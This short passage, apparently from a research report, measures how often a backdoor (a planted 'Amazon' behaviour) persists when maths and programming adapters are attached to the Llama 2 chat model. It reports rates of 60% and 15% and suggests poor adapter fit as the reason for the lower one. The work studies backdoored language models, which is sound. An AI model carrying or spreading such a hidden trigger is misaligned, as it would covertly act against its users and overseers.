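Backdoors survive less predictably when an adapter is attached to a model it wasn't trained on. On the chat version of Llama 2, the "Amazon" rate was 60% for the mathematics adapter but 15% for the programming one. The programming adapter also made the chat model slightly worse at programming, so its backdoor may have weakened because the whole adapter fitted the new model badly.
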